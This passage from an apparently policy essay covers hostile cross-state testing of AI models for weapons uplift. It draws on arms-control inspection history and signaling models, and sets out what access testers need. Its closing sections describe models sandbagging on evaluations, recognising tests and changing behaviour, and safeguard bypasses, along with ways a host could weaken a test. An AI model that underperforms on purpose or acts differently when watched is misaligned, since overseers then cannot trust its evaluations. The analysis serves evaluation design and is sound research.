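Other sources support the outline of this story but not every detail. Kelly confirms that the Soviets accused the United States after the tour, but says they alleged a "mothballed capability", which is a weaker charge than an active programme. He also lists things that Alibek plays down or leaves out, including derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff and usable test grids at Dugway, which the Americans had used for defensive work around the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviets therefore had real objects to point to. Slides on the Soviet programme from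 CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, confirm that Kalinin recommended continuing. They also note that the Soviets "still lie about what they see", which probably refers to this tour. None of this confirms the attached summary, for which Alibek appears to be the only witness, and he is not always reliable. He writes that nobody had considered using SS-18 missiles to carry germs before 1988, but the slides date that work to the 1970s and add that it stalled and never produced a weapon.

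American deception may have fed the suspicion. According to slides from CISSM, after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, American double agents told the Soviets that it had secretly kept an offensive programme. CISSM adds that the available Politburo papers never mention this, so the effect of the deception is unknown.

The December tour is the nearest precedent for a rival red team. The United States said it had no biological weapons programme, and the Soviets visited sites of their own choosing to check. They saw only remnants of an old programme, but their government still made an accusation. The value of a rival's report depends partly on how far outsiders can correct for that sort of bias, and the tour gave them little information for doing so. The visiting teams reported only to their own capitals, and the American and British reports were still classified when Kelly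 wrote.

### Pfizer, and Kelly's verdict

In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. But in the visits of 1993 and 1994, American and British inspectors could see only four sites, and the Russians defined a site by its legal owner. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, where suspicious organisations shared the location, the inspectors could enter neighbouring premises only by giving up a visit somewhere else. They still found evidence of biological activity after 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

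People who saw the same thing could also reach opposite conclusions. When a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute in November 1992, the American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers thought the inquiry was superficial and were deeply frustrated by the work still going on there.

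The Russians chose two Pfizer sites for their return visits, one in Vigo, Indiana, and the other in Groton, Connecticut. The Vigo site had been a plant for making and loading anthrax weapons in the Second World War, and its remains were plainly from the 1940s. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably did not harm the company's business, but they alarmed the American drug industry. The industry's hostility, he writes, contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

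Evans Medical in Liverpool had a much easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Government advisers helped the company handle the requests for access, and it showed that it had done nothing illegal.

An AI developer would be in a similar position to these companies, because its government would be offering a private firm's secrets to settle a dispute between states. The contrast with Evans suggests that early government help matters, though one company in each country is weak evidence.

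Kelly blames the failure mainly on Russia, which never fully accounted for its past and current work and never let the inspectors into its military biological sites. But he also faults the design. The United States and Britain wanted something like a challenge inspection, which is one-sided, but Russia won return visits, which let it make counter-accusations and draw attention away from its own programme. Kelly concedes that reciprocity was hard to avoid and at least kept the visits going. He also thinks managed access failed because it needs a high level of cooperation, and inspectors assume the worst when a host with a record of lying covers something up.

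Russia pressed for detailed "rules of the road", including objectives agreed by both sides and a two-day limit on visits. According to CISSM, it also demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The talks stalled, and they ended after Washington did not answer a letter the Russian foreign minister sent in April 1996.

The visits did confirm what Pasechnik had said about the sites the teams saw, and Kelly credits them with encouraging President Boris Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. They worked fairly well as a search for violations but did not persuade anyone that the violations had stopped.

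### Eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors answered to a UN chairman, and Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return, so this was not a case of rival states inspecting each other. But many of the inspectors were on loan from governments hostile to Iraq, above all the United States.

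UNSCOM needed help from those governments. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had been a US Marine intelligence officer, explains in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that the UN had nobody trained to read photographs from spy planes, so UNSCOM had to recruit such people from intelligence services. In his view this was not espionage as long as the recruits worked only for UNSCOM's chairman. UNSCOM also had real inspection work to do, because Iraq had hidden its entire biological weapons programme, among other things. In 1999 UNSCOM was still reporting large gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons.

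By then the Clinton administration had confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio traffic. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reports that American officials gave UNSCOM the information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

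The other operation is harder to defend. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that US technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

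Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October when the revelations came out, but they made it much harder to bring UNSCOM back. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and its chairman, Richard Butler, announced that he would not seek another term. Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan both worried that the charges could make future treaties harder to verify. A UN panel, most of whose members came from the inspection bodies themselves, concluded that Iraq needed inspections at least as intrusive as before, but that the UN should use its own employees wherever possible.

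### Why some inspections built confidence and others destroyed it

Politics explains part of the difference. The missile and nuclear-test inspections began in 1988, when both leaders wanted agreements, but Moscow had a large illegal programme to hide at its biological sites. Four cases are too few to separate such causes cleanly, but they suggest three conditions that matter for an AI test.

Inspection is easier when both sides can measure the thing in dispute. At Votkinsk the question came down to the length of a missile stage, and in Nevada to the yield of a nuclear test in kilotons. Measurements don't settle a dispute by themselves, as the years of accusations over seismic readings show, but they let both sides argue about the size of the error and then reduce it. The biological teams had no such measurement. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and Kelly notes that every site they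 visited in Russia could have served either purpose. Testing for weapons uplift is more like those biological inspections. Testers could count how many tasks novices complete with and without a model, but the count would help only if both governments had agreed beforehand on the tasks and on how big a difference matters.

The role of reciprocity is less clear, since the biological visits were reciprocal too. It seems to help when both sides accept equivalent checks under rules they have already agreed. The Soviets learned little at Magna but received equal treatment. In the biological visits, one side was pursuing a specific suspicion, and the other used its return visits to manufacture a matching one. If the United States and China each submitted an AI model for testing, either could be tempted to respond to a positive finding about its own model by reporting one about the other's. Setting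 the tests and the publication date beforehand would make that harder.

Control over what inspectors collect matters as much to the visitors as to the hosts. In Iraq there was too little control, and the inspectors' own chairman did not know what the equipment in his buildings was recording. At the Russian biological sites, the hosts restricted sampling, recording and access so heavily that they would have had trouble proving even an innocent site innocent. Votkinsk came closest to a good balance, with instruments that both sides had approved and that measured little beyond what the inspectors needed to know.

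## What a state signals by accepting a hostile test

Outsiders can learn something from a host's acceptance of a hostile test only if a host with a dangerous model would have been less willing to agree. Economists worked out the logic of such inferences in the 1970s and early 1980s, and applying it to an AI test takes only simple arithmetic. Historical cases fit this logic less well, because some states with nothing to hide have resisted inspectors and some with a lot to hide have let them in.

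### Signals that cost a liar more

In the standard example, from *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify productive workers when they can't observe productivity. *Signaling to Experts* summarises the model as one where education is pure waste but can still work as a signal, because it is harder for less productive workers. Suppose a firm pays 2 to workers it thinks are productive and 1 to everybody else. The effort of getting a degree is as bad as losing 0.6 in pay for a productive worker and 1.2 for an unproductive one. Since the degree raises pay by 1, only the productive worker gets one, and the firm is right to pay graduates more. If the effort were equivalent to 0.6 for both workers, both would get a degree and the firm would learn nothing. A burdensome signal is therefore informative only if the burden is greater for dishonest senders than for honest ones.

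Autor points out in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture on Spence, that the losses from signaling can also exceed the value of the information. This applies to hostile tests too, since the secrets a host gives away are a real loss even if everyone ends up better informed.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to states and described two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging for their own public to punish them later if they break their word. Accepting a hostile test has elements of both. The secrets the host reveals to the testers are a sunk cost, because it loses them whatever the result. The damage from an exposed lie is closer to tied hands, because it comes later and falls mainly on hosts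 that lied.

An act that both sinks costs and ties hands can still be a bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that military mobilisation does both, and leaders in its model sometimes bluff, which they don't do in models with only one kind of cost. The result may not carry over exactly from armies to AI tests, but it is a reason to work through the host's choice step by step.

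### Why silence looks bad

A related argument holds that a host that refuses a test must have something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the underlying reasoning in 1981. Suppose ten sellers have goods worth 1 to 10, and each can show buyers a reliable certificate of that value for free. If nobody shows one, buyers pay the average, 5.5, so the sellers with goods worth 6 or more do better by showing theirs. Buyers then infer that the remaining goods are worth 1 to 5 and offer 3, so the sellers with goods worth 4 and 5 show their certificates too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to show one.

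The argument fails if sellers must pay for certificates. If each certificate costs 2, the process stops with five sellers still silent, and buyers cannot tell the seller whose goods are worth 5 from the one whose goods are worth 1. An AI test has the same problem because it exposes secrets. In addition, a hostile tester's report is not a reliable certificate, and a developer may not know whether its model gives uplift.

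### A small model of acceptance

Call a host clean if its declared model gives no significant uplift, and guilty if the model does and the host knows it. For either host, a clean report is worth *B*, an accusation costs *L*, and the secrets that testers see during the test cost *s*. As before, *d* is the probability that the testers find real uplift; *f* is the probability that they falsely accuse a clean host. Refusing the test pays 0. The clean host accepts if

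(1 − *f*)*B* − *fL* − *s* > 0

and the guilty host accepts if

(1 − *d*)*B* − *dL* − *s* > 0

The table sets *B* at 10 and *L* at 20, so an accusation hurts twice as much as a clean report helps.

| *d* | *f* | Clean host gets | Guilty host gets | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 8.5 − *s* | −8 − *s* | Only the clean host, if *s* is below 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 8.5 − *s* | 4 − *s* | Both, if *s* is below 4 |
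| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 − *s* | −8 − *s* | Only the clean host, if *s* is below 1 |

Both conditions follow from the rule that a host accepts the test if its chance of being accused is below (*B* − *s*)/(*B* + *L*), which is 0.3 when *s* is 1. Acceptance distinguishes the two hosts when that threshold lies between *f* and *d*.

The clean host always does better than the guilty one by (*d* − *f*)(*B* + *L*), or 16.5 in the first row. The secrets drop out of this expression because both hosts lose them. The hosts differ because the guilty one is more likely to be accused, and if *d* were equal to *f*, no sacrifice of secrets would tell them apart. Secrets can still matter at the margin. In the second row, an *s* of 5 would keep the guilty host out, with a payoff of −1, and leave the clean host with 3.5. But the host would gain this credibility by helping a rival, and a more searching test would achieve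 the same thing.

*B* also depends on what outsiders think of the test. If they knew that *d* was only 0.2, they might treat a clean report as worth 5 instead of 10. A guilty host would then gain nothing, even before counting the loss of its secrets, and would refuse the test. But if guilty hosts refused, a clean report would be worth 10 again, and some of them would accept. Weak tests should therefore attract some guilty hosts even when outsiders know the tests are weak.

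If every clean host accepts the test and one guilty host in four does, an outsider who starts with a 30% suspicion of uplift should lower that estimate to about 10% when a host accepts. A negative finding from the test in the first row then lowers it to about 4%. If the outsider had expected every host to accept, the same finding would have left the estimate at about 15%.

Refusals are harder to interpret, because clean hosts may refuse too. Suppose the estimated probability of guilt is 30% before the host responds, and all guilty hosts refuse. If all clean hosts accept, a refusal proves guilt. If half of the clean hosts refuse, a refusal raises the estimate only to 46%, and if nine in ten refuse, it rises only to 32%.

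Governments might punish refusal so that more clean hosts accept. In the first row, a penalty of 5 would lead the clean host to accept whenever *s* was below 13.5, while the guilty host would still refuse. A penalty of 10 would be too high, because the guilty host would also risk the test if its secrets were worth less than 2. Both hosts would then accept, and outsiders could learn only from the test result.

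A host that doesn't know whether its model gives uplift falls in between. If it puts the chance at 30%, its total risk of an accusation in the first row is 21.5% and it gets 3.55 − *s*. Its acceptance shows that it is fairly confident its model gives no uplift, but that confidence is informative only if it has examined its own model carefully.

### Why a clean host may refuse

The model treats *s* as a fixed number, but testers who see more of the host's AI model are both more likely to find uplift and more likely to learn secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory of arms control on this trade-off between transparency and security. In that paper's model, one state may arm in secret and a rival may monitor it. Closer monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but also shows the rival how to attack or outbuild the state it is watching.

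For an agreement to work, the state must be open enough that secret arming isn't worthwhile, but closed enough that the rival would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has seen. If deterring secret arming takes more openness than the second condition allows, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. In an online appendix, they point out that without a deal, a state in their model stays closed even though its rival already knows it will arm. Its only reason for staying closed is to protect its position in a future conflict.

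The same trade-off can be put into the acceptance model by letting *d* and *s* rise together. The numbers here are invented, with *f* at 0.05:

| Access | *d* | *s* | Clean host gets | Guilty host gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.2 | 1 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 4 | 4.5 | −12 |
| Full | 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 | −27 |

Both hosts accept thin access and refuse full access. Only the clean host accepts moderate access, so only that level distinguishes them. If the secrets were worth two and a half times as much, the clean host would also refuse moderate access, and none of the three levels would distinguish the hosts.

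Using a rival as the tester probably makes the problem worse, because the host would reveal information to the competitor it most wants to keep it from. A rival's bias also matters, since it could lead to false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as they become more likely, because a state can comply and still be punished. They suggest a third-party monitor as one way to ease the trade-off, provided both sides trust it.

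A host with no violation to hide may still oppose inspection because it would expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that France would see how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth. An AI developer could have a similar worry, since testers who find no weapons uplift may also find that the model is less capable than customers and investors believe.

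Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to monitoring AI training and expects a self-reinforcing cycle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Daley thinks better analytical tools could make this worse, because they also let a monitor infer more from harmless-looking data.

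### Three inspections or seven

During the nuclear test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how much inspection was enough. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three inspections a year were sufficient and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

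In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 it withdrew the idea, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies" (both moves are listed in Time's chronology of the talks). The Soviet Union renewed its offer in December 1962 because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In his reply to Khrushchev, Kennedy (1963) welcomed Soviet acceptance of the principle of on-site inspection but did not accept the number.

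On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections a year. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer permit any, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. (A later American history says he withdrew the offer after the treaty was signed, but Harriman reported the withdrawal by telegram on 15 July.) Harriman denied any intention to spy and saw little point in arguing, according to the Office's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

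Three and seven were both, as Daley says, political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should tolerate, but the number also affected the odds of catching a secret test. In 1965, American officials estimated that a better seismic network would leave about nine unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.5. If one of nine such events were a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would reach it 33% of the time and seven visits 78%. With the payoffs used above, and ignoring secrets, a guilty state is indifferent between accepting and refusing when the risk of being caught is exactly one in three. Inspectors would have chosen sites better than at random, and a cheating state would probably have tested more than once.

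Technology soon narrowed the gap. In July 1965, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that three inspections could detect as much as seven could have in 1963, according to its own history of the talks (1968). The agency's director had already suggested considering two or three inspections if Moscow renewed the offer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected that a few inspections would make little difference, because the United States would not notice small tests and so would have no reason to request one.

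The Americans could learn very little from the Soviet refusal about whether Moscow planned to cheat. A 1963 paper for the agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote, concluded that the main Soviet worry was military, since access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information". A Soviet government that intended to comply would have had the same worry.

One of the agency staff's 1965 proposals would also have let a country accused of secret testing clear itself by requesting an international inspection. As in the AI arrangement, the accused would have made the first move, but it would not have had to open its territory to the accuser's own staff.

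### South Africa, Libya and Iraq

South Africa comes closest to behaving as the model predicts a clean host would. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not tell them that it had once built nuclear weapons. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had made six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty, and his government offered the inspectors broad access. The inspectors compared the uranium in storage with the enrichment plant's old operating records, and later that year reported no reason to doubt the South African account.

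By then *d* was fairly high, since a hidden bomb would probably have left a gap in the uranium accounts. *s* was low because the programme was over and officials had destroyed most of its technical papers. De Klerk also had a lot to gain from ending his country's isolation. Yet South Africa had accepted routine inspections in 1991 while concealing its past programme. Accepting them was some evidence about the material it still held, which the inspectors were there to check, but very little evidence of its general candour.

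Libya was guilty and still let in experts from rival states as well as international bodies. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. American and British experts had visited Libyan sites before the announcement and helped to remove equipment afterwards. This is consistent with the model because Libya confessed first, so it no longer had to fear exposure of the programmes it admitted. Refusing would also have hurt Libya, which was still under American sanctions. In October, Western governments had stopped a ship carrying parts for its uranium centrifuges.

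Libya's disclosure was still incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared chemical weapons he had hidden. A state can accept intrusive inspections by its rivals and give up real weapons in front of them while hiding others. Gaddafi's fall may also have made other governments warier of such deals, and North Korea has cited it as a reason to keep its own weapons.

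Observers made the opposite error about Iraq before 2003, when they took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it had banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the security service that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that service, because it had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States had already used inspections for spying and was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

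In the model's terms, *s* was enormous and a clean host refused. Senior American officials read the refusal as a sign of guilt. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but that did not change the official view. Iraq had lied about its weapons for years, so the officials were right to start out suspicious, but they should not have treated the refusal as strong further evidence. After the war, many people explained Saddam's behaviour as an attempt to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it.

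Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That seems too confident. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of invasion, and they visited palaces and found no stockpiles. The United States still invaded the following March. By then it may have placed almost no value on a finding of no weapons. If *B* is zero, a clean host in the first row of the model gets −1 − *s* and has no reason to accept. A rival that wants others to submit to its tests has to be willing to reward a clean result.

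### Acceptances that cost little

A government can get some credit for openness at little risk, for example by offering inspections it expects the other side to refuse. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Britain proposed a test-ban plan in 1962 with fewer inspections than the American one. Kennedy was fairly sure Moscow would reject it because it still included some inspections, and he considered going along with it so that the Soviets would take the blame. Moscow did reject it. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe on its own soil, confident that the Soviets would refuse. In 1984 the Defense Department favoured proposing unimpeded access to all government facilities under a future chemical weapons treaty. The Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United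 States should not make "proposals it cannot itself accept".

A state that makes such an offer risks having it accepted. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States called for inspections at any time and place. The National Security Archive (2019) dates the proposal to March 1987 and reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing to it. Coe and Vaynman trace the idea back to the first round of talks in 1980–83. American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have opened secret aircraft and industrial sites to Soviet inspectors. Reagan backed down, and a Soviet spokesman praised the softer American position, as Time reported. The final treaty limited inspections to agreed places.

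An AI host could bluff in the same way, by inviting a rival it expects to decline. An open invitation to "any government" is therefore weak evidence. The invitation is stronger evidence if the host names the model, the dates and the access testers will get in advance, and lets a third country take up the offer if the rival doesn't.

The other low-risk method is to accept a real test that gives the testers too little access to find anything. A host might give them two days with its public chatbot, with all filters on. This would expose almost nothing that a paying customer couldn't see, so *s* would be close to zero, and a guilty host would accept as long as its risk of detection stayed below one in three. The testers would probably find no uplift, and the host could truthfully announce that a rival had tested its model and found none. Outsiders can guard against this by asking whether a host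 with a dangerous model would have agreed to the same terms. They can't judge that without seeing the terms, so a host that keeps them secret deserves little credit for accepting the test.

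## What access the testers need

To judge the terms of a test, outsiders need a common way to describe the testers' access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access to a model into three levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What testers can do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
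| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning | Abilities that appear under prompting, and some ways round the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Train the model on their own data, adjust how it picks words, and see some internal signals | Abilities that appear only after training, and answers too rare to turn up in a few tries |
| White-box | Read and alter all of its internal activity, and train it towards objectives they define | Behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger, and possible signs that the model is holding back |

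A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability and then picking one. Black-box testers see only the tokens it picks. Grey-box testers can also see the probabilities, so they can spot a short answer that the model would give once in a thousand tries without asking a thousand times. White-box testers can trace and alter the calculation inside the model.

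Outsiders can't tell from the access level whether the safeguards were on. Charnock and colleagues count a version without refusal training as black-box access, because the testers still see only its answers. They also treat information and time separately. A host could tell the testers which subjects it removed from the training text and how much weapons-relevant material got past its filters, which would show them where to look. But documents can't fully replace access. For example, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour is very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training set.

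Black-box access is probably too little for a hostile test, because the testers depend on finding the right prompt. Grey-box access lets them train the model, which is the most direct way to bring out an ability that prompting misses. Some white-box checks would also help, and testers could run them without holding the model's file. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. Deeper access still gives testers more information they could steal.

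### Conditions for a serious search

The host should supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Testers can usually get round refusals, but that takes time they could spend on the weapons question. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading developers' models, once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation it needed several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but it could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. The testers also need the ordinary version, because the public would use it and because refusal training may alter a model's abilities.

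The testers also need to train the model further, because a model may have good knowledge of a subject but apply it badly to practical planning until it is trained on some worked examples. But training can also add knowledge. If the testers train the model on their own government's weapons documents and it then gives an excellent answer, they learn little about what knowledge it had before. They could keep the answers they are looking for out of the training data and give the same training to an older model that both sides consider harmless. Only the declared model's advantage over the older one would then count against the host.

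A rival worried about the host's weapons programme might object to that restriction, since the host's scientists could train the model on secret files. The objection is fair, so the no-uplift claim should specify whether it covers such training. A claim that covers it is much harder to support, because the testers don't have the host's files.

The testers should choose which tools the model can use, because a model that can search the literature or run specialist software may do far better than the same model in a chat window. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's finding that models with such tools are increasingly useful for parts of biological design and can automate some of them. The host should also agree in advance to an amount of computing time. Charnock and colleagues point out that usage limits on an ordinary account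 can keep evaluators from getting statistically meaningful results. A host could use such limits to weaken the testing without openly refusing anything.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI Act, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had less time, and those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Matching the 1,500 hours that outside testers spent on Beam would take nine or ten people working full time for 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones. A hostile test that includes training and a trial with human volunteers would probably take two or three months.

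Finally, the testers need privacy from the host. Their questions may reveal which weapons problems their own state has solved and which it has not. A host that can read the questions could also adjust its filters during the test, or prepare the next model to fail on those questions. The testers would lose this privacy under the compromise in which the host's staff run the prompts while the testers watch. One alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that it could run only code that both sides have approved. They add that approval gets complicated when evaluators want to train the model or examine its internals instead of asking it a fixed list of questions. A hostile red team would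 want to change its methods constantly, so it may be simpler to use a small data centre that both governments trust.

### What weapons specialists add

Commercial testers can compare a model's answers with textbooks and published papers. A state with weapons specialists can also compare them with unpublished knowledge, such as which steps slowed its own engineers and which published methods don't work. Britain already combines both kinds of expertise, since its defence science agencies work closely with the AI Security Institute, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

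Such a state is therefore unusually well placed to judge whether a model could help another state's weapons programme. If the model solves a problem that the state's own specialists have failed to solve, it may be able to help any programme in the world. But this standard is much too high for judging whether a model could help terrorists. A model that only matched a government specialist could still teach a novice a great deal, so testers can't rule out uplift just because they learned nothing new. They need to compare the model both with their specialists and with what a novice could find without AI.

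Even an impressive answer does not prove uplift. Specialists ask better questions than novices, and they notice mistakes and ask again, so some of the expertise in a transcript is their own. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, only about 36% of its plans will have none. A specialist could fix the others, but a novice might not notice the mistakes. Laboratory work also takes manual skill that a written answer can't supply.

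The testers could treat a striking answer as a reason to run a controlled trial. One group of volunteers would attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills with the model, and another would attempt it without AI. If 10% would succeed without AI and 30% with the model, each group needs about 60 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reflection's trial had only ten in each group. A trial with 120 volunteers is expensive, but a government could easily afford it.

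### What 300 failed attempts rule out

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of drawing dangerous help out of the model, independently of the other attempts. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the testers succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per attempt (*p*) | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
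| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 59% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The formula also gives an upper limit on *p* when every attempt fails. At 95% confidence, that limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. After 300 failures, *p* is probably below about 1%. In the scenarios where all 200 of Gray Swan's attempts on Beam failed, the limit is 1.5%.

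A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. If the rate is 0.5%, testers who make 300 attempts will see no successes about 22% of the time, while an adversary who makes 1,000 will succeed at least once 99% of the time. However, the adversary has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which a government weapons scientist might be able to do but a novice often couldn't.

The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers who try 30 wordings of each of ten ideas have made 300 attempts, but if success depends entirely on the idea, these count as only ten independent attempts. The limit on *p* for a new idea is then 26%, not 1%.

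Above all, *p* applies only to one method used on one model. Three hundred failed prompts put no upper bound on the success rate of an untried method, such as training the model on a few dozen examples. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the testers' methods include one that works, and that, if so, they use it often enough to have a 95% chance of success. Their overall chance of finding the uplift, *d* in the earlier formulas, is then about 67%. After a negative finding, an outsider who started with a 30% suspicion should lower it to 13%, rather than the 2% implied by the 95% figure alone.

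Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that 70%. The testers can get a rough idea of it by first practising on a model in which a third party has hidden a harmless ability. They should also record the number of attempts for each method separately, because a single total doesn't show which methods they tried too few times.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score may also be deliberate. A host could train its model to do badly on weapons tests, or a model could underperform because of goals it picked up in training. Evaluators call both sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because evaluators may not know the model's real ability. The paper's experiment avoids this problem by taking harmless questions that each model has already answered correctly and asking them again, labeled as a dangerous-capability test. A drop in the score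 is then a sign of sandbagging. Weapons testers can't use this method if the model has never answered their questions correctly.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models. Some would underperform on tests under certain conditions, while the others kept their abilities but had training meant to confuse the investigators. In the first phase, a second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and searched the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It misclassified four of the five models. Random guessing would do that badly or worse about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, but it gives no evidence that they were better.

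White-box access alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews the research and reports that detectors based on a model's internal activity vary in performance from model to model and have difficulty recognising new kinds of deception. The methods it lists for recovering hidden abilities rely largely on further training, often on models that researchers built to withhold an ability until given a password.

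Training can expose a hidden ability because relearning is usually quicker than learning. If the model's score jumps after training on a few examples that contain none of the missing knowledge, the model probably had the knowledge already. If the same examples improve other models but not this one, it probably lacks the knowledge, although a host that knows which training method to expect could prepare the model to resist it. Saved versions from earlier in the model's training would also help. If weapons knowledge fell suddenly between two versions but knowledge of other subjects did not, the testers would know where to look. The developer may have removed the knowledge for good reasons, so the testers would still have to find out whether it is gone or only hidden.

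Developers can't fully rule out hidden abilities in their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can underperform selectively only if it can tell when somebody is testing it, and by 2026 many models could. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses an audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors linked a concrete choice the model made to a belief that it was being tested, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much, or in which direction, this belief changed the model's behaviour.

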